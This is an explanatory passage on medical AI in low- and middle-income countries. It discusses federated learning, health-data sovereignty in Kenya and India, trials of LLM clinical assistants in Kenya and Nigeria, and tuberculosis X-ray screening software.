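Spoken histories can cover past illnesses sooner than scanning new forms can. A woman of 60 can describe today a heart attack she had in 2011, so researchers don't have to wait ten years for her history. She may not remember the year, though, and she cannot report high blood pressure that nobody measured. UK Biobank's self-reported diagnoses had the same problem with dates, and one model learned a false pattern from the 1 July convention. Spoken histories are therefore likely to be more useful to the patient's doctor than to someone training a model that uses age in days.

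### Training a model without moving the records

Some hospitals have usable records but cannot legally share them, or do not want to. Federated learning lets them train a model together without putting the records in one place:

1. A coordinator sends the same starting model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains it on its own patients, using its own computers.
3. The hospitals send back the adjusted parameters and keep the records.
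4. The coordinator averages the parameters, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more patients, and sends out the new version.
5. They repeat the process until the model stops improving.

*TWICE* describes an earlier project that used federated learning to train one model across three health systems. The model used data from the first 24 hours of a hospital stay to predict 12 later events, such as a patient needing a ventilator. Other projects have included hospitals in low- and middle-income countries, but the method can't help a hospital that has only paper files, because each participant needs digital records in the same format, as well as computers and staff who can run the training.

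Averaging can also leave a small hospital with little influence. If a Kenyan hospital with 2,000 patients joined an American one with a million, its patients would have about 0.2% of the weight, and the shared model would be close to one trained only on the American patients. Federated learning would probably do more for a group of similar hospitals, such as the two in Vietnam, where training at one helped at the other.

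### When a donor stops paying

Scanners, surveys and linked databases need money every year, and in many LMICs it comes from foreign donors, who can withdraw it. Tuti and colleagues observe that donor-dependent systems for HIV and tuberculosis perform better than the rest of routine health reporting in sub-Saharan Africa.

Health data in poor countries can depend heavily on one funder. USAID had supported the Demographic and Health Surveys since the 1980s, and for many poor countries these household surveys were the main source of national figures on child deaths and vaccination. The Trump administration ended the survey programme in February 2025, leaving some surveys unfinished, and the Gates Foundation later provided interim funding. Johnson and colleagues had taken South Africa's national asthma and COPD figures from its 2016 survey. Researchers also need recent surveys of this kind to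 recalibrate imported models.

Cuts to HIV programmes also threaten their patients' records. KenyaEMR in Homa Bay, for example, depends on donors. Two or three missing years would harm a trajectory database more than a monthly report. The ministry can resume its totals when the money returns, but a model would treat the gap as healthy time for every patient.

### Who controls the records

Foreign funders can also demand data in return. In December 2025 Kenya and the United States signed a five-year health agreement in which the United States would provide up to $1.6 billion. The Consumers Federation of Kenya went to court, arguing that the agreement put Kenyans' medical data at risk. A week after the signing, the High Court in Nairobi suspended the parts that involved sharing personal health data until it could hear the case. The Kenyan government said it would share only combined or anonymised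 data.

One argument for sharing records is that scarce data harm patients. If foreign researchers cannot use Kenyan records, they will build tools without them, and the tools may work badly in Kenya. A small country may never have enough patients with a rare cancer to train a model on its own. Donors can also reasonably ask whether the drugs they pay for reach patients, although they can usually learn this from monthly totals, without anyone's name or medical history.

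People who favour national control of health records point out that a government that needs money for HIV drugs cannot easily refuse to share them. A foreign company could use the records to develop a product and sell it to the country that supplied them. Sharing is also hard to reverse, because a Kenyan court can stop further transfers but has little power over copies already abroad.

Patients also have reason to worry about leaks by local health staff. *Electronic medical records in low-resource settings* (Ogundipe, Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten studies from six African countries. Health workers in Ghana feared that careless colleagues would reveal who had HIV, tuberculosis or a mental illness, which could put patients off returning for care. In Uganda, a survey of 265 government health facilities found that 35% of managers knew about the national data protection law, and fewer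 than one in ten facilities had a data protection officer. A ministry that wins control of its records from a foreign government and keeps them in the country would still have to prevent such leaks.

Kenyan health managers and researchers disagreed about whether to ask each patient for consent. Most were strongly in favor, but some thought a general notice was enough when the research served public health. Getting individual consent is difficult where many patients cannot read or have never used a computer. Requiring it can also bias the data if the people who refuse differ from those who agree.

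India offers one model of national control that still allows sharing. The Medical Imaging Datasets for India programme (MIDAS) collects medical images from Indian hospitals, scores each dataset out of 100 and grades it from bronze to diamond. The score covers how well the images represent the population, as well as documentation, technical quality and governance. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* (Rana, Bhagat and colleagues, 2026) presents MIDAS as an example of data sovereignty, by which it means that the institutions closest to the patients decide how to collect the data, who may use them and how to share the benefits. Storing the data in India would not be enough to meet this definition.

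The first gold-graded dataset, in October 2024, contained 1,000 images of mouth lesions from six Indian cancer centres. Anyone may use it for non-commercial purposes. It had 738 downloads within a month of joining India's national AI repository. A dataset on lesions of the dura, the membrane around the brain, followed in March 2025. Downloads indicate interest in the data but don't show that care has improved. Some of the paper's writers also work for the Indian Council of Medical Research, which helps to run MIDAS.

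Rana and colleagues want LMICs to build a similar shared system, with common grades for data and payments to developers whose tools pass tests on local patients. It would need continuous funding because datasets need new images and corrections. They suggest development loans, grants and a small charge on medical tests that use AI.

Disease histories would be harder to share in this way. A list of dated diagnoses over 20 years may fit only one person in the country, even without a name, whereas an image of a mouth lesion with the patient's age and sex reveals little about who the patient is. A ministry that wanted foreign researchers to study such histories could have their models tested where the records are held, as Shmatko and colleagues did with Delphi-2M in Denmark. The ministry would first need to have the records, and it would need its own staff to run the tests and check what left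 the building.

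## Whether AI tools that need no patient history improve health

Health workers can use some AI tools for patients who have no medical records. An LLM assistant needs only notes on the current visit, and chest X-ray software needs only one image. If these tools make patients healthier, a country can benefit from medical AI without decades of linked hospital records. The best evidence comes from clinics in Kenya and Nigeria, where LLM assistants improved what health workers wrote but have not yet clearly improved patients' health.

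### Tools that use one visit or one image

AI Consult is an LLM assistant at Penda Health, a company that runs private clinics in and around Nairobi and treats more than 1,000 patients a day. Clinical officers, who have about three years of medical training, see most patients without a doctor beside them. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how the tool works:

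1. The clinical officer types the patient's complaint, examination findings, tests, diagnosis and prescriptions into the clinic's electronic record.
2. Each time the officer leaves one of these fields, the system sends everything typed so far to an LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4o. It adds a summary of clinical guidelines and examples of suitable responses.
3. The LLM returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, and yellow is a warning the officer can choose to open. Red opens a message that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.
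4. The officer decides what to do.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, the officer who saw him, thought he had a cold until the tool showed a yellow warning to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

With almost no history to work from, Delphi-2M could have given only the average risks for a baby boy. GPT-4o also needed no local training data. Nobody had trained it on Penda's patients, so a new clinic could use the same assistant.

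Chest X-ray software is also trained before it reaches the clinic, on images that people have labelled. It gives a new X-ray a score for signs of tuberculosis and can mark the suspicious area. A screening programme chooses a cut-off score and sends people who score above it for a laboratory test, usually on sputum. The programme needs an X-ray machine and a laboratory, but not the patient's earlier records.

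### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics, where about half of the 106 clinicians had access to AI Consult. Independent doctors checked the notes for errors without seeing patients' names. The last column of the table shows how common each error was without the tool, calculated from the other two figures.

| Type of error | Reduction with the tool | Visits needed to avoid one error | Implied share of visits with the error, without the tool |
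|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11.3 | about 28% |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 27.8 | about 36% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | about 35% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | about 55% |

These are large gains in clinics where more than half of visits involved a treatment error. The clinicians also seemed to learn from the tool, since the share of visits in which their first entries triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35% over the study.

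In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors who counted errors saw only the notes, so they could not tell whether a clinician had examined a patient more carefully or just written more down. OpenAI and Penda, whose staff did most of the research, also had an interest in a good result.

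### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a cluster-randomised trial of an almost identical version of AI Consult. Each cluster was one clinical officer's patients. Of the 103 officers at 16 Penda clinics, 52 were randomly assigned to get the tool and 51 to use the same record system without it. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in designing the trial or analysing it.

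The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and the main analysis covered 9,347 of them. Research assistants telephoned the patients after 3 and 14 days, without knowing whose officers had the tool. A panel of Kenyan family doctors then decided which patients had treatment failure, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, having a diagnosis missed and dying.

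Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The data fit reasonably well with any true effect from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase, so the trial did not show that the tool reduced treatment failure.

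The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions because the share of patients who saw an officer with the tool varied between clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, for example, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at the Pipeline clinic the numbers were 90 and 585. This imbalance can reverse a result. Suppose the tool cuts failures by a fifth, from 1% to 0.8% in one clinic and from 4% to 3.2% in a second. If officers with the tool see 1,000 patients in the first clinic and 3,000 in the second, they have 104 failures. If officers without it see 3,000 in the first and 1,000 in the second, they have 70.

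The adjustment is therefore reasonable, but the apparent benefit depends on it. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. This adds less support than it seems to, because their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

The tool did improve the officers' notes. Doctors reviewed 2,000 visits without knowing which officers had the tool, and they gave higher ratings to the diagnoses, treatment plans and completeness of the notes from officers who had it. But officers could copy the LLM's suggestions into the record, so some of the better notes may have been copied from the LLM.

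Better advice did not always change what officers did. The panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 918 of them safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's choice unjustified in 716 cases. A more accurate LLM would do little to change this, because most of the advice was already good.

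### Why a modest gain needs so many patients

Most of Penda's patients recover whatever the clinic does. About 60% had a fever or an infection, and many such illnesses clear up without treatment. This leaves few treatment failures for better care to prevent.

With 4,700 patients in each group and a failure rate of 2%, there would be about 94 failures in each group. Chance alone would often make the two counts differ by 20 or more, so if the tool prevented a tenth of failures, about nine, the difference would be indistinguishable from chance.

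The number of patients a trial needs in each group is roughly:

patients per group = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here p is the failure rate without the tool and q is the rate with it. The figure 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual threshold for significance. Halving the difference between p and q roughly quadruples the number of patients, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. The trial's designers then allowed for half as many patients again, because patients who see the same officer tend to have similar results. Applying the formula and this allowance to both groups gives:

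| Outcome | Rate without the tool | Rate with the tool | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 2% | 1% | about 6,900 |
| Treatment failure | 2% | 1.5% | about 32,000 |
| Treatment failure | 2% | 1.8% | about 219,000 |
| Death or admission to hospital | 0.4% | 0.3% | about 164,000 |

Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a halving of treatment failure (the first row), with a target of 9,000 patients that allowed for some loss to follow-up. Expecting so large an effect was optimistic for a tool that only gives advice. Their adjusted estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, close to the second row, so a trial about three and a half times as large might show whether that gain is real.

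Deaths and hospital admissions are better measures of health, but they are rarer. Only 31 patients in the main analysis died or went into hospital, 14 with the tool and 17 without. Agweyu and colleagues say that detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, who led the project at PATH, the global health organisation that sponsored the trial, told NPR it would take about 139,000. Penda takes less than five months to see that many patients, so the main obstacle to such a trial is probably the cost of obtaining consent and telephoning everyone.

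Because of the 14-day limit, the trial could not show any longer-term benefit. Patients with high blood pressure rarely suffer a stroke within two weeks of a missed diagnosis, and only 1.5% of the trial's patients were over 55. But the trial also recorded whether officers diagnosed and treated long-term diseases, and the tool did not improve either. Officers with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults, compared with 5.5% for officers without it. Of those diagnosed, 17% started treatment in the group with the tool and 24% in the group without it. Chance could explain both differences.

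### Notes that doctors liked and patients' doctors did not

A study in Nigeria suggests that judging care from written notes can make an LLM look more useful than it is. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) covered 660 patients at two private clinics in the city of Kano. Community health workers with a three-year diploma examined each patient, wrote a plan of tests and treatment, and could revise it after receiving comments from an LLM. A doctor separately examined and treated the same patients, so the LLM's advice did not affect their care.

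Afterwards the doctor compared the health worker's two plans, in random order, without being told which one the LLM had influenced. An error in the record system disrupted the random ordering for the first few weeks, so the ratings come from 491 later visits, about 450 of which had complete data. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.

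Doctors who had examined the patients found errors in 64% of the health workers' original plans. The LLM reduced this by about one percentage point, which could be chance. Missing medicines became slightly less common, falling by 2.5 points from 38%. The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and they were more positive than the doctors, saying after 95% of visits that the LLM had helped them give better care.

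Three other doctors, from a university and a teaching hospital in Kano, then read the notes of 59 patients without meeting them. For these patients the two groups of doctors reached different conclusions:

| Who judged the plans of the 59 patients | Plans with an error before the LLM's comments | Change after the comments |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors who had examined the patient | 93% | 4 points lower, possibly by chance |
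| Doctors who read only the notes | 63% | 16 points lower |

Abaluck and colleagues picked these 59 patients because the treating doctors had seen serious faults in their plans or large changes between versions, so the percentages do not describe ordinary patients. The disagreement seems to come mainly from patients with high blood pressure. The LLM recommended more care for them, which the readers valued highly and the treating doctors did not. The readers had more training and may have been right about the long-term risk, or the treating doctors may have known that a patient would not take the drugs.

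Laboratory tests provided a check that did not depend on either group. The LLM led health workers to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, which would have saved money. One health worker also dropped a test that would have been positive, but this was the worker's own mistake, because the LLM had advised confirming a positive test before treatment. The LLM also led health workers to add 27 anaemia tests and 15 urinary infection tests, and one of each was positive. Health workers did not become significantly better at giving the right treatment for these three conditions.

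The LLM made nearly four suggestions per patient. Of these, about 53% would have brought the plan closer to the doctor's and 35% would have moved it further away. The health workers followed a third of the suggestions and were only slightly better than chance at picking the good ones.

The Kenyan and Nigerian results both date from 2025. Current LLMs are much stronger than GPT-4o and would probably give better advice, but their only information about the patient would still be what the health worker had noticed and written down.

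### The records these tools still need

AI Consult needs no patient history, but it does need an electronic record of the present visit. Penda has used an electronic record system since 2017, but many public clinics in Kenya, including most in Homa Bay, use one almost only for patients with HIV. The tool sends the record to an LLM over the internet, so clinical officers who write on paper or have no connection cannot use it. The tool cost only four cents per patient, but that excludes the computers, the record system and the staff time.

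Poor notes explained part of the LLM's weak performance, but not most of it. When Abaluck and colleagues reran the LLM on the same health workers' plans but replaced the workers' description of the patient with the doctor's, its suggestions about laboratory tests improved and those about drugs hardly changed. Poor notes are a much smaller problem than the missing data that trajectory models face, because a clinic can improve its notes right away but cannot obtain ten years of past diagnoses.

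Penda's history suggests that simpler software can greatly improve care. In 2019 and 2020, it added decision trees to its record system to remind clinicians how to treat common conditions. Within a year, the share of care that followed national guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%, although Penda was also improving quality in other ways. Agweyu and colleagues think these high standards left AI Consult less to improve, and that weaker clinics might gain more. But those clinics are also the least likely to have the record system that AI Consult runs in.

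Some developers are trying to build tools that don't need typed notes. In Nigeria, PATH is testing a free telephone hotline that lets health workers get answers from an LLM without an internet connection, according to GeekWire's *PATH launches landmark AI study in Africa*. The trial is due to cover 3,000 consultations. In Rwanda, community health workers use a smartphone to record their conversation with a patient. Software transcribes it, and an LLM suggests a diagnosis and whether to refer the patient. PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025) calls this a "silent" trial, because an expert panel judges the suggestions and the health workers never see them. The trial can test whether an LLM can process spoken Kinyarwanda, but not whether patients benefit.

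The Rwandan project has reached few of the country's community health workers. By December 2024, about 1,500 had the government's smartphone application. Rwanda has about 58,000 of these workers, according to The Borgen Project.

Other evidence from Rwanda concerns the quality of LLMs' answers rather than their effect on care. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers in four districts and compared answers from five LLMs with those of local clinicians. Such a test can rule out an LLM that gives bad answers, but the results in Kenya and Nigeria show how easily good answers can fail to improve patients' health.

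### Chest X-rays for tuberculosis

Software that needs no patient history has a better chance of improving health when it screens for tuberculosis. An X-ray can reveal the disease in people without typical symptoms, who would otherwise be diagnosed late or not at all, and one course of drugs usually cures it. The software also does the work of a specialist who is often unavailable. In Taraba, a Nigerian state of 4.3 million people, the public health facilities have six working X-ray machines and two radiologists, according to a presentation in Stop TB Partnership's *TB Innovations in Africa*.

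South Africa has used the software widely. WHO estimates that 249,000 people there fell ill with tuberculosis in 2024 and about 54,000 died, according to allAfrica's *54,000 TB Deaths in South Africa in 2024, According to WHO* (2025). Rennie Naidoo reports in The Conversation Africa that a study in rural KwaZulu-Natal used the software to screen nearly 10,000 people, and that a national programme has screened more than 450,000.

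Naidoo attributes the larger figure to the Stop TB Partnership, an international body that coordinates work on tuberculosis. It comes from Gustav Eschberger's slide in that set of presentations. Eschberger works for Vertice, a South African company that supplies mobile clinics, X-ray software and patient-management software. The Partnership's *Background and Reading Materials for Session 6* describes the session as short talks by innovators about their own work. The supplier was therefore describing its own project, which it ran with the Global Fund and South Africa's health department. The figure is plausible, but it is not from an independent study.

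The same slide shows that more than 8,500 people started treatment, about one for every 53 screened. It does not show how many people laboratory tests found to have tuberculosis, so we cannot calculate from it how many of them went untreated. It also does not show how many people finished treatment or died. Some of the 8,500 would have gone to a clinic later with a cough and got the same drugs. For them, the programme's benefit was earlier treatment and fewer infected relatives.

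The programme was also small compared with the epidemic. At its later pace of about 30,000 people a month, screening 450,000 would take 15 months. The 8,500 people treated equal about 3% of those who fell ill in 2024 alone. South Africa's health department wants to go much further with its *End TB Campaign Plan* (2025), which sets a target of 5 million tuberculosis tests and includes digital X-ray screening.

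A project in Mozambique's prisons screened 10,735 prisoners for tuberculosis, using software-interpreted X-rays and other health checks. Staff identified 2,134 possible cases, and tests confirmed the disease in 307. Checks for symptoms alone had probably missed many of these cases. Staff also offered preventive drugs to 3,120 prisoners, but only about half (1,600) began taking them.

The medical charity Partners In Health estimates that 42% of people with tuberculosis in Lesotho get treatment and that treatment succeeds in 80% of cases, so about 34 of every 100 people with the disease are treated successfully. If screening found the 58 who go untreated and clinics treated them equally well, the number would rise to 80. Detection would help much less with high blood pressure, because most of the people it found would still have uncontrolled blood pressure.

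In the charity's pilot areas, the share of estimated cases that were found rose from 22% in the year to June 2022 to 93% two years later. The charity had introduced software for reading X-rays along with portable machines, more laboratory testing and visits to patients' contacts. None of these programmes had a randomly chosen comparison group, so the effect of the software alone is unclear. The trial in Malawi, where X-ray software shortened the wait for treatment, remains stronger evidence of the software's effect.

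Even screening works better with some patient history. South Africa's plan directs tests at people who have HIV, live with a tuberculosis patient or have had tuberculosis before. To identify them, a clinic needs only a few facts about each person, which patients can usually supply if the clinic has no record.

### What one visit cannot predict

An LLM assistant or an X-ray can help with a patient's current illness. A disease-trajectory model estimates which illnesses the patient will have later, and one visit usually provides too little information for this. Suppose two 50-year-old men come to a clinic with the same cough and blood pressure. One has had three related diagnoses in the past ten years, and the other has had none. If neither mentions his history, an LLM would give them the same advice, while a trajectory model with their records would estimate different risks.

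Part of this gap is easy to fill without linked records. Patients can describe past illnesses when prompted by an LLM, and a nurse can use WHO's charts and measurements from a single visit to estimate ten-year heart risk. Trajectory models should help most with diseases that have no such chart and with patients who have unusual combinations of diagnoses.

To improve health, clinics must also act on the risk a tool identifies. In the Kenyan trial, officers classed about half of the adults they assessed as being at risk of type 2 diabetes, but tested only about one in twenty of those at risk. More warnings from a model trained on decades of records would probably not have helped, because the clinics were not following up most of the warnings they already had.

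Planning is a stronger reason to want patient histories over time. A health ministry that wants to know how many people will need dialysis in 2040 has to estimate how many people with diabetes will develop kidney disease, and how quickly. Data from single visits don't provide that rate. Screening programmes can show where a disease is common now. Partners In Health, for example, maps new tuberculosis cases in Lesotho to find clusters. This helps with an infection that spreads between neighbours, but less with diseases that take twenty years to develop.

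LLM assistants could help create the missing records, since officers with AI Consult wrote more complete notes and Penda keeps them electronically. Clinics would still have to link each patient's notes over many years.

It would be unfair to compare the Kenyan trial with trajectory models as if they had been shown to improve health. The published tests of Delphi-2M, DT-Transformer and Comet measure how well the models predict disease, not whether patients live longer when doctors use the predictions.

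### Whether rich countries gain more

An LLM assistant's effect on the health gap depends on how much it helps patients in rich countries as well as poor ones. Richard Riley, a statistician on the Kenyan trial, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that researchers still need to test whether the trial's findings apply in higher-income countries, where standards of care are already high.

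Two randomised trials on written cases allow a rough comparison between Pakistan and the United States. In Pakistan, 58 doctors worked through up to six cases in 75 minutes, using their usual resources with or without GPT-4o. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports average scores of 71.4% with the LLM and 42.6% without it. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). In an American trial by Goh and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion* describes, 50 doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

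Gates and others who expect AI to narrow the gap would predict this. With the LLM, the Pakistani doctors nearly matched the Americans. But the trials used different LLMs and may have used different cases and marking. The Pakistani doctors also took 20 hours of training in using AI before their trial, according to LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers led it. Some of the 27.5 points may be due to training that most doctors in poorer countries will not get.

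In both trials, the LLM alone scored higher than the doctors who used it. But in Pakistan, doctors did better than the LLM in 31% of cases. These cases tended to contain warning signs or details of the patient's situation that the LLM had missed. An LLM working without a doctor might therefore help most where there is no doctor to consult, but it might still miss some of the most dangerous cases.

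The gap between rich and poor countries also depends on how many doctors use an LLM, so larger gains per doctor in poor countries may not narrow it. Suppose that 80% of doctors in a rich country use an LLM and gain 2 points each, while 5% of doctors in a poor country use it and gain 27.5. The average gain across all doctors is 1.6 points in the rich country and about 1.4 in the poor one. The poor country's average gain is larger only if more than about 6% of its doctors use the LLM. A country could reach that share far more easily than it could assemble forty years of hospital records.

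However, these points measure reasoning about written cases, and the Kenyan and Nigerian studies show that such gains can carry over only weakly to patients. No trial has yet measured how the same LLM assistant affects patients' health in both a rich and a poor country. The comparison is easier for tuberculosis because the disease is rare in most rich countries. X-ray screening that leads to treatment therefore saves lives mostly in poorer countries, and the more effective it is, the more it narrows the health gap between countries.
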